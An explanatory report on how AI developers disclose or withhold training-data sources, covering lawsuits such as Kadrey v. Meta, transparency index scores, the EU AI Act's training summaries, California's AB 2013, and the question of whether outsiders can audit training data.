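| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Five collections, with sizes and shares of the mix | Common Crawl and Wikipedia; its own labels for the rest |
| Llama (Meta) | February 2023 | Seven collections, with sizes and shares | All, including Books3 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Public and licensed data | None |
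| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Total tokens, all "publicly available" | None |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | Shares by type of content | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Internet text, public and private datasets, synthetic data | None, apart from its own crawler |

Early papers described their training data in detail but left out some sources. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that the book collections Books1 and Books2 made up 16% of the training mix, without explaining where the books came from. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), from Google's AI lab DeepMind, has an appendix that breaks down the MassiveText corpus by language and type of text, to the nearest million tokens. The appendix lists about 20 million English books but gives no source for them.

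Meta disclosed more about the data for its first Llama model. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) stated which years of Common Crawl they had used and which software licences they had accepted. They named both of their book collections: Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright, and the Books3 section of the Pile. They also criticised rivals for using undocumented data, giving the label "Books – 2TB" as an example.

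OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) the next month. It gave no details of the dataset, the model's size, the hardware or the training method, citing the "competitive landscape" and "safety implications". The change had begun slightly earlier. OpenAI never identified the data it added for GPT-3.5 in 2022, according to *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on errors in AI security research.

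By July 2023, Meta was as vague as the rivals it had criticised. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described its two trillion tokens of training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". The paper said that Meta had used no data from its own products, had tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information, and had drawn more heavily on the most factual sources, but it did not name any source.

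Other developers that release their weights vary in how much they disclose about their training data. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what six of them published. The Falcon team listed its sources and the share of each. Google and Alibaba gave the total amount of training data for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, but not the proportions.

Vague descriptions are now normal for leading models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic calls the training data a "proprietary mix". Even in its *Training Data Summary* (2026), which EU law requires, Anthropic describes its private datasets only as "covering diverse domains and content types".

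### How the Llama paper became evidence

On 7 July 2023 the authors Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta. In their complaint, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), their lawyers used public documents to connect Llama to particular books:

1. Meta's table listed 85 gigabytes of "Books", and the text beneath it named Books3 as one of the two sources.
2. EleutherAI, the research group that assembled the Pile, had written in 2020 that Books3 came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site that the lawyers called a shadow library.
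3. The person who compiled Books3 had said publicly that it contained "all of Bibliotik".
4. Anyone could download Books3 and search it for particular titles.
5. The authors' own books were in it, and the lawyers attached a list.

The authors got this far without discovery. Their lawyers could call Books3 the dataset "that Meta has admitted to using". They also quoted Meta's statement that its data was "compatible with open sourcing", and replied that copyrighted books ordinarily are not compatible unless their owners have put them under an open licence.

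If Meta had written only "Books", as DeepMind did, the lawyers would have had nowhere to start. Naming a source therefore makes discovery nearly certain, which more than tripled expected damages in the earlier cost example.

Lawyers later used Anthropic's own disclosure against it in a similar way. *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude*, a forum post on the authors' 2024 suit, quotes a passage about a December 2021 Anthropic research paper. Anthropic had written that its dataset came mostly from the Pile and included "32% internet books", and the lawyers called "internet books" a code word for pirated copies.

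Meta won most of the case even though it had disclosed its sources. In November 2023, the judge dismissed most of the authors' claims apart from the one over copying their books. Skadden wrote in *Court Grants Motion To Dismiss in Kadrey AI Training Data Case* (2023) that the ruling "all but shuts the door" on some of their theories. Meta won the copying claim on fair use in June 2025. But it spent nearly two years defending itself, and the suit gave the authors access to its internal records.

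The later papers were vaguer and named no sources, but the authors' lawyers still used them to identify records to request. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374*, the lawyers asked the court to make Meta hand over the data mentioned in numbered sections of its Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers.

### What the Transparency Index measured

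The best measure of the change across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition is by Wan and colleagues. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information the company discloses about its main model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

Changes in method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies they had scored before released new information on about 17 indicators each. For 2025 they replaced 55 indicators, altered 36 and kept nine. Several are now stricter. For example, describing a model as capable of "text generation" no longer earns a point. Fewer companies also took part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies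 contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

Some of the fall is nonetheless real. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, raised their scores under the stricter rules, and IBM's 95 is the Index's highest score ever. OpenAI lost 14 points. Meta fell by 29 points to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral fell by 37 points to 18. It had stopped submitting its own report, but that alone is unlikely to explain its fall, because Anthropic had also stopped and lost only five points. Stanford had published no 2026 edition of the Index by early December 2026.

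A developer's total score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index is a poor guide to how much it discloses about training data. Llama 2 ranked first in the 2023 edition, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, even though Meta had stopped naming its data sources.

The 2025 Index has 20 indicators on training data. Twelve cover acquisition, including the five largest public datasets, the name of the crawler, the sources of licensed data and what the developer paid for it. Three cover processing. The other five cover the data's properties: its size, languages and subjects, and whether any outsider has access to it or could recreate it.

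| Company | Weights public? | Main customers | Acquisition | Properties | Total out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Yes | Businesses | 100% | 100% | 95 |
| Writer | No | Businesses | 58% | 40% | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | Businesses | 92% | 0% | 66 |
| Anthropic | No | Both | 25% | 0% | 46 |
| Google | No | Both | 33% | 0% | 41 |
| Amazon | No | Businesses | 17% | 0% | 39 |
| OpenAI | No | Both | 8% | 0% | 35 |
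| DeepSeek | Yes | Both | 17% | 20% | 32 |
| Meta | Yes | Consumers | 33% | 20% | 31 |
| Alibaba | Yes | Both | 17% | 20% | 26 |
| Mistral | No | Both | 0% | 0% | 18 |
| Midjourney | No | Consumers | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| xAI | No | Both | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| **Average** | | | **31%** | **15%** | **41** |

Without IBM, the averages would be 25% for acquisition and 8% for properties. IBM is the only company that names the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported on licensing deals for years. Training data was also among the most opaque topics in 2023 and 2024, so stricter indicators don't fully explain the low scores in 2025.

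### Did the lawsuits cause the silence?

Kandpal and colleagues, in EleutherAI's announcement of the Common Pile, say that lawsuits have "not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices" but have drastically reduced transparency. The claim about sourcing is too strong, since Anthropic spent millions replacing pirated books. To support the claim about transparency, they note that papers from 2020 to 2022 disclosed far more than later ones, and that researchers at some companies told them lawsuits were the reason they could not publish work on data. That testimony is anonymous and second-hand, but it comes from people in a position to know.

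The order of events does not settle whether worry about copyright led OpenAI to stop naming its sources. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-3.5's data in 2022 and nearly all details of GPT-4 in March 2023, before authors first sued it in mid-2023. But programmers had sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub over an AI coding tool in November 2022, and OpenAI had already deleted Books1 and Books2. The company could therefore have been worried about copyright before any author sued.

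Meta published the Llama 2 paper less than two weeks after a group of authors sued the company, but it had probably decided what to put in such a long paper before then. It may have been reacting to earlier suits against other companies. Meta had also offered the first Llama to researchers under a non-commercial licence, while businesses could use Llama 2. A commercial release weakens a fair use defence somewhat and gives competitors more reason to study the paper, so both fear of lawsuits and competition could explain why Meta stopped naming its sources.

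In the 2025 Index, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, all defendants in prominent copyright cases, averaged 25% on data acquisition. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had faced no comparable American suit, averaged 11%. If lawsuits were the main reason developers stopped naming their sources, the companies that had been sued should have scored lower. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the groups are tiny and a company can keep quiet to avoid being sued. Disclosure also affects lawsuits, since Meta's openness helped authors sue it.

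The five companies that release their models' weights scored an average of 52% on data acquisition, against 18% for the eight that do not. Most of this gap comes from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, averaged 22%, so whether a developer releases its weights is a poor guide to whether it will name its sources.

The details each company hid are the most useful evidence of its motive. A developer worried about competitors would hide whatever helps them build a similar model, including the original's size, training method and data proportions. One worried about copyright owners would hide where the data came from, but could safely publish the rest.

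OpenAI's GPT-4 report fits the competition explanation because it also withholds the model's hardware and number of parameters, which copyright gives a company no reason to conceal. Meta's conduct fits the liability explanation better. The Llama 2 paper gives the training settings, the 3.3 million hours of processor time and an estimate of carbon emissions, but not the data sources. For Llama 3, Meta disclosed that about 50% of the tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Those proportions could help a competitor somewhat, but they would hardly help an author find out whether her book was used.

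The evidence on Meta has a weakness, because competition could also explain some of its silence about sources. Anyone who downloads an open model can see its architecture, so the data is one of the few things its developer can still keep secret. Finding good proportions for the data mix takes work. Google settled on Gemma 2's mix by testing alternatives, and Alibaba used an earlier model to improve Qwen2.5's. Sources can be valuable too. *Appendix B Redline* (2025), a marked-up copy of the authors' later complaint against Meta, alleges that the company viewed its book datasets as among its most valuable training data. But competition doesn't explain why Meta had named all its sources in February 2023, when it was already competing with OpenAI.

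### The reasons companies gave

Companies rarely mention copyright when they explain why they don't name their sources. OpenAI cited competition and safety in its GPT-4 report. When news publishers later sought its training data in court, it again gave commercial reasons, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). These explanations are weak evidence against a legal motive, because a company that admitted to hiding its sources from copyright owners would help them argue that it had infringed wilfully.

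Safety can justify withholding some technical details, but a list of ordinary sources reveals little that is dangerous. The best argument for secrecy is that someone who knew which websites a developer relies on could plant misleading text there. Kandpal and colleagues argue that safety instead favors disclosure, because if models can learn dangerous knowledge from their training data, outsiders need to know how developers filter it. They say that no company warning of this danger on the basis of its pretraining had disclosed its filtering.

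Effort is a poor explanation for withholding a basic list of training datasets, because a developer has to choose the datasets and their proportions before training. OpenAI's table for GPT-3 had only five rows. Documenting the rights to billions of web pages would take much more work, but few people were asking for that. Among the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 Index, one said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

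Observers tend to attribute the secrecy to both competition and liability. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, say developers became secretive to gain an advantage and "skirt liability". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that some of the information is proprietary, but adds that nondisclosure can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. Secrecy has also been legal by default in some countries. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* notes that UK law does not require developers to publish information about the copyright works they use.

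Competition probably explains why OpenAI stopped disclosing details first and withheld so much. Fear of copyright claims better explains why Meta stopped naming its sources while still publishing most other details. The two motives reinforce each other, because once the market leader discloses nothing, a competitor that keeps naming its sources takes on a legal risk that the leader avoids. But Wan and colleagues point out that incentives shared across the industry cannot explain why IBM scored 100% on data while others scored zero.

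### Developers that still publish

Stability AI was still naming its sources about a year after Getty sued it over its image generator. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) lists every dataset used to train a small language model and how heavily each was used. Getty's suits were about photographs, not text, which made this disclosure less risky. Secrecy would not have done much to stop Getty anyway, because Getty could see distorted versions of its watermark in the generated images. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an American judge cited those watermarks in April 2026 when she let Getty's trade mark claims proceed. Stability AI may have become less open since the report, as it did not respond when the Index team contacted it in 2025.

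Some developers publish the training data itself. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released three trillion tokens of text with *Dolma* (2024), and Kandpal and colleagues name Hugging Face, Zyphra and LLM360 as other exceptions. Apertus and the Common Pile are also exceptions.

Data without copyright problems is easier to publish, but developers can publish other data too. The Common Pile's developers can publish their list of sources because their licensing rules are strict. Dolma contains ordinary web pages that are still under copyright, but its publisher is a non-profit. A non-profit has a better fair use argument than a company and less money to pay damages, so it is a less attractive target for lawsuits. Publishing data is also part of its purpose, whereas a company selling access to a chatbot gains little from it.

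These protections are limited. EleutherAI was a research group too, and rights holders still forced the Pile offline. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* adds that the Pile's pirated books became a liability for the companies that had used the dataset. A company that trained on a questionable dataset may face a lawsuit even if the research group that published it only has to take it down.

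IBM is the most informative exception because it is a large company with plenty of money to lose. It gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data and describes the data in enough detail for others to recreate it. Disclosure is a selling point for IBM because it sells mainly to businesses, which may inherit legal problems from the models they use. Its advertising contrasts its Granite models with "some models trained on pirated data". But selling to businesses does not by itself lead a company to disclose its data. Amazon also sells to businesses, and it scored 17% on acquisition and zero on properties.

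Model size may also affect whether developers name their sources. IBM says its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Granite, Apertus, Comma and Stable LM 2 are all much smaller than the leading commercial models. A developer that needs tens of trillions of tokens has far more sources to check and is more likely to have some it would rather not name.

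## Disclosure forced by courts and statutes

When an AI developer won't name its data sources, a judge can order it to show them to plaintiffs, and a legislature can require it to describe them publicly. American lawsuits have produced much more detail than any statute has, but the public sees only a small part of it.

### How lawyers inspect a training set

The parties to a US lawsuit usually start discovery by agreeing on a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material. Usually only the other side's lawyers and approved outside experts may see material in the strictest category, so an author who sues over her novel may never see the evidence about it.

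Training sets are too large to hand over easily, and developers don't want copies leaving their control, so lawyers inspect the data on site. In September 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for the authors suing it in California inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet access. Visitors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring in recording devices. They could take notes but not copy any of the data into them.

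In the New York litigation, OpenAI gave the newspapers' experts two virtual machines, isolated computers that exist only as software, for running searches. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one of them. The engineers recovered most of the files but not the original folder structure and file names, which the newspapers needed to show where the copied articles had been used. The newspapers' lawyers, who had spent more than 150 hours on the searches, said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

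Finding a work is slow even with access to the data. Cleaned text may lack the author's name and copyright notice, so a search for an author can miss a book that is in the data, and the experts have to search for passages instead. The two sides also negotiate which datasets to open, whose messages to search and which search terms to use, and a magistrate judge settles what they can't agree on.

### Chat logs and deleted books

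Plaintiffs also want records of chatbot answers, because answers that replace an article or a book are evidence of market harm. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. That duty ended in September. In November, she ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats, but Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

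OpenAI's changing explanations for why it deleted Books1 and Books2 led to a dispute over legal privilege. In November 2025, Wang ruled that the company could not offer a reason and also withhold it as privileged, and ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it would challenge the order. Deleting a dataset can therefore lead a court to demand evidence of why the company deleted it.

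### What became public and what stayed sealed

Evidence usually becomes public when a party attaches it to a court filing and the judge refuses to seal it. Meta asked Judge Chhabria to seal passages about its use of LibGen. He refused in January 2025, writing that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" and did not protect business secrets.

The case brought out details that Meta had left out of its papers on Llama. The unsealed filings included a message from a Meta engineer who wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". According to an internal memo, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen after the question went up to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg. The plaintiffs' lawyers later told the court that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from shadow libraries through a single site. The record also showed that Meta had discussed spending up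 to $100 million on licences before giving up on them.

The Anthropic case revealed the pirated library and the programme of buying and scanning books. Documents unsealed in January 2026 added the scanning programme's internal name, Project Panama, and a planning note that read "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Anthropic was therefore keeping quiet about the part of its collection that Judge Alsup found lawful. Fear of losing in court can't fully explain that secrecy. Anthropic may have wanted to stop rivals from copying the idea, or to avoid bad publicity for destroying books.

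The settlement then produced a public, searchable list of the 482,460 works it covered. The list is far more specific than anything a large developer has published voluntarily, but it shows books that Anthropic downloaded, without identifying which ones the company trained on.

Much else stayed sealed, including Anthropic's spreadsheet of the data mixes for its models and whatever the inspectors found in OpenAI's training data. The public has also seen a skewed selection, because lawyers quote the messages that help their side. A developer with unremarkable records would probably make no headlines. A settlement usually ends discovery before a trial can bring out the rest.

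### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open-source developers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The summary must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. The table lists each part of the form beside the entries in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

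| Part of the form | What the provider must give | What OpenAI entered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider and model | Contact details, model names, any model it modified, date of EU release | GPT-6 Astra, not a modified model, 3 September 2026 |
| Size and content | One of three size ranges for each type of data, kinds of content, languages, latest collection date | The top range for text, images, audio and video; some data as late as 6 August 2026 |
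| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the others | Common Crawl |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which types of data | "Other", a box that OpenAI added beside "Yes" and "No", with a note about "broad partnerships" |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | No names |
| Crawled data | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, a list of the top domains | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026, kinds of site but no domains |
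| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it, if on the market, and information about any others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or commissioned writing | Data made by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals |
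| Opt-outs | Measures to respect rights reserved under Article 4 | Its crawler is designed to obey robots.txt |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoids or removes it | Filters and classifiers that "may" be among its measures |

The list of domains is the most useful field for copyright owners. A provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A personal blog would rarely appear on such a list, and a domain name doesn't show which articles the provider took. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell owners on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

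The rule also covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. Snapshots of Common Crawl count as a public dataset, for which the provider gives a name and link but no domains. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would not have to list any domains, even if the archive contains many news sites.

The rule that developers must name large public datasets has a similar gap. A dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the publicly available data of its type. If a model's public text came to 10 trillion tokens, its developer would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. Books3, the collection that led authors to sue Meta, has 196,640 books at perhaps 100,000 tokens each, or about 20 billion tokens. The developer could use all of it and mention it only in a general description.

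OpenAI's entries show how vague or incomplete answers on the form can be. In the field for domains, it wrote that the most relevant ones include "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", along with other categories, but it named no sites. It gave a starting date of about March 2013 for its crawled data, more than two years before the company existed, without explaining who collected the earliest part. The summary does contain some new information. OpenAI says that it uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude, and that it takes steps to apply opt-outs to public web datasets as well as to its own crawling.

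### Trade secrets and dates

The Commission based the amount of detail it requires about each source on how secret it thinks that source should be. It requires the most detail about public datasets and the least about licensed data. It reasons that the owners of licensed works already know about the deal because they signed it. That is true of a newspaper, but the academics whose publisher sold their books to Microsoft without asking them had signed no such deal. Developers also don't have to name private datasets bought from a data broker that has no licence from the owners, unless their use is already publicly known. A developer that wants to reveal less therefore has some reason to buy data privately instead of using public collections.

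The form does not require developers to give the proportions of the mix, and its middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for settling for these ranges instead of the exact sizes the group had proposed. The mandatory fields also leave out articles that a chatbot looks up to answer a question, unless the model is trained on them. Developers increasingly pay publishers for that use, so the summary discloses little about this growing part of the market.

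The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. A provider that trains a model further must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026.

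### From five summaries to eighty

Few developers complied in the year between the duty taking effect and its enforcement. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), a study supported by Mozilla, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish group SpeakLeash and the image company Bria. They also assessed a similar document that Microsoft had posted for its Phi-4 model but had not called a summary under the Act.

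Each document was scored on 242 points, such as whether the provider had given both a name and a contact address. Each point earned full, half or no credit and was weighted by importance. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score covers how easily a reader can find and understand the information.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
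| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In an article that March, Blankvoort and colleagues wrote that all but Phi-4 clearly met the Act's standard. The paper is more reserved, describing three as good efforts and saying that SpeakLeash, which referred readers to outside documents for its list of datasets, still had something to fix. The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much the public learns. Bria scored well with a short document, and it says that it trains only on licensed data, for which the form requires almost nothing.

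Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. In December 2025, Open Future objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral were releasing new models without proper summaries after signing the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the Act. Small teams had produced summaries, so difficulty was a weak excuse for the leading companies.

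By mid-2026, leading developers had begun to diverge in their use of the template. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, noted that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI still had not used it, and attributed this to the later deadline for older models. That deadline can't explain Anthropic's case, because the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, well after the duty began for new models. The lack of any penalty before August is a better explanation.

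Summaries then appeared quickly. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 on 7 August. The Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80, including summaries for models from autumn 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Amazon and xAI had all published at least one. Some of the growth comes from Microsoft clearing a backlog. It published 12 of the 16 summaries awaiting assessment, several of them for models whose summaries were not due until 2027. Even so, the rise from a handful in January to dozens in August is good evidence that developers responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty itself.

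The AI Accountability Lab gives the summaries from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google's gets C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. All six summaries with an A or A+ for transparency come from European developers, such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. In August, the Lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but did not specify the snapshots they had used, information that would have let owners check for their own pages. The Lab's assessment of the Claude Opus 5 summary, *Claude Opus 5*, found that it names no individual dataset except Common Crawl. Anthropic gives the crawling period as March 2024 to July 2026 and writes that its crawlers "may be exposed to" most kinds of public online data.

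The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Google has the most, with 14. Anthropic has six, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. OpenAI has four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, though it published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these models may share a summary with a related model, or the Lab may have missed their summaries, since it found several others only by following a chain of links.

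IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, had the two highest totals in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the tracker shows no published summary from either. It lists summaries as missing for four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's models. A company can evidently be open with customers and researchers without filling in the EU's form, and a company that fills it in can still reveal little.

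### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office had chosen developers that had not published the training-data form or answered its informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor use of their models.

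Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December) that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. His firm represents AI providers before EU regulators, and he describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower may matter more than a form, because an employee can know that a summary leaves out a dataset.

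Virkkunen did not name the companies, so the clearest sign of any effect is what they have published since. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Its tracker now includes summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but still none from Alibaba or Moonshot. The timing fits a response to the requests, though these companies may already have been preparing their summaries.

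A company that ignores a formal request or otherwise breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, which was Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026, the maximum is about $1.4 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's settlement with authors. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

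In the earlier example, naming its sources added $315 million to a developer's expected damages. Publishing an honest list would then save the developer money only if silence carried more than about a 22% chance of the maximum fine. A vague summary is cheaper than either option because it makes a fine less likely without giving copyright owners much to use, which would explain the many C grades. This should stop working if the AI Office starts using its power to treat "academic and technical repositories" as a failure to list domains. But the Office does not check whether a provider used particular works, and owners who suspect infringement still have to go to court.

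The European Parliament called for stronger transparency in March 2026. In its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promised to check training-data summaries against the template and to consider further ways to give copyright owners the information they need to license and enforce their rights. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that a legislative proposal could follow in early 2027.

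### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems offered to Californians. The California Legislature paper quotes the law as defining these systems by their ability to produce synthetic content that "emulates the structure and characteristics" of their training data. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, without the long grace period the EU gives older models.

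The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website, with twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
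- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether it used synthetic data

As written, the first item requires more than the EU form because it makes no exception for licensed or private sources. But the law doesn't define how specific "high-level" has to be and sets no penalty of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short notices that describe categories of data without listing individual datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares disclosure laws like California's and the EU's to nutrition labels, which are supposed to be easy to understand. Unlike nutrition labels, however, these notices mostly don't give quantities.

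Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to block the law. It argued that its list of datasets is a trade secret that the state would be taking without payment, that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, and that the wording is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would expose any of them.

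Under the ruling, xAI has to explain to a judge what is special about its datasets to prove that disclosure would reveal a secret. But if a vague notice satisfies the law, xAI loses little by complying. xAI later published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, and Maynard reports that the company says it has not signed the Code of Practice. Signing is optional but the summary is mandatory, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU form protects private sources more than AB 2013 does, so xAI can comply in Europe without conceding its California case, but doing so weakens any claim that describing its training data at all would ruin the company.

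### Who sees what, and how often

| | Discovery in US lawsuits | EU summary | California notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees it | Lawyers and approved experts; the public sees what judges unseal | Anyone who can find it | Anyone |
| Detail | Individual files, passages and internal messages | Large public datasets, crawler names and, so far, kinds of website | Twelve general items |
| How often | Once per lawsuit, for the models in dispute | At each release, with updates after further training | At each release or substantial modification |
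| Who can compel it | Someone with a claim that survives early dismissal | The AI Office | The law sets no specific penalty |

Discovery exposes the facts that developers most want to hide, but only for a few companies and often years late. Meta's messages about LibGen became public in 2025, almost two years after the first Llama, when Meta had already released several newer models. Providers publish EU summaries when they release a model, even if nobody has sued them, but they choose the wording.

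Statutory disclosure and litigation could each help the other. The complaint against Meta depended on a single named dataset, and a list of domains could give other copyright owners a similar basis for suing. Developers resist listing domains for the same reason. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over scraping, and a summary that included reddit.com would have given it evidence. A plaintiff who finds a dataset in a company's files that the summary left out can also report it to the AI Office, if the protective order allows.

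### Bills in Congress and proposals in Britain

American law has no federal equivalent of either statute. The TRAIN Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work get a subpoena for the relevant records from a court clerk, without suing. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. This would help authors who can't afford a lawsuit just to learn whether they have a claim. Developers would need good enough records to answer the subpoenas, and answering would be burdensome if thousands of owners asked at once.

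The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would instead make developers file a notice with the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. The notice would be much more specific than the EU's list of domains, and much harder to produce for a web crawl, where nobody knows who owns most pages. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

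In Britain, the House of Lords tried repeatedly in 2025 to add a disclosure duty to a bill on data use. The House of Commons rejected it, and the Data (Use and Access) Act became law that June with only a promise of government reports on copyright and AI. In its March 2026 report, the government dropped its earlier preference for a European-style exception with an opt-out. British copyright owners can still read the summaries that AI companies publish for the EU.

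## Whether outsiders can check training data

Readers of an EU summary or a California notice have to trust the developer's description of its training data. Auditability is how far outsiders can determine for themselves what data a model was trained on, and it has roughly four levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | What they still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published description | Names, sizes or categories of datasets | That the description is true and complete |
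| Searchable corpus | The full training text, which anyone can search | That the developer trained on this text and nothing else |
| Supervised access | One auditor inspects the data under confidentiality terms | The auditor, and that the developer showed everything |
| Proof | Evidence linking the stated data to the finished model | The assumptions behind the mathematics |

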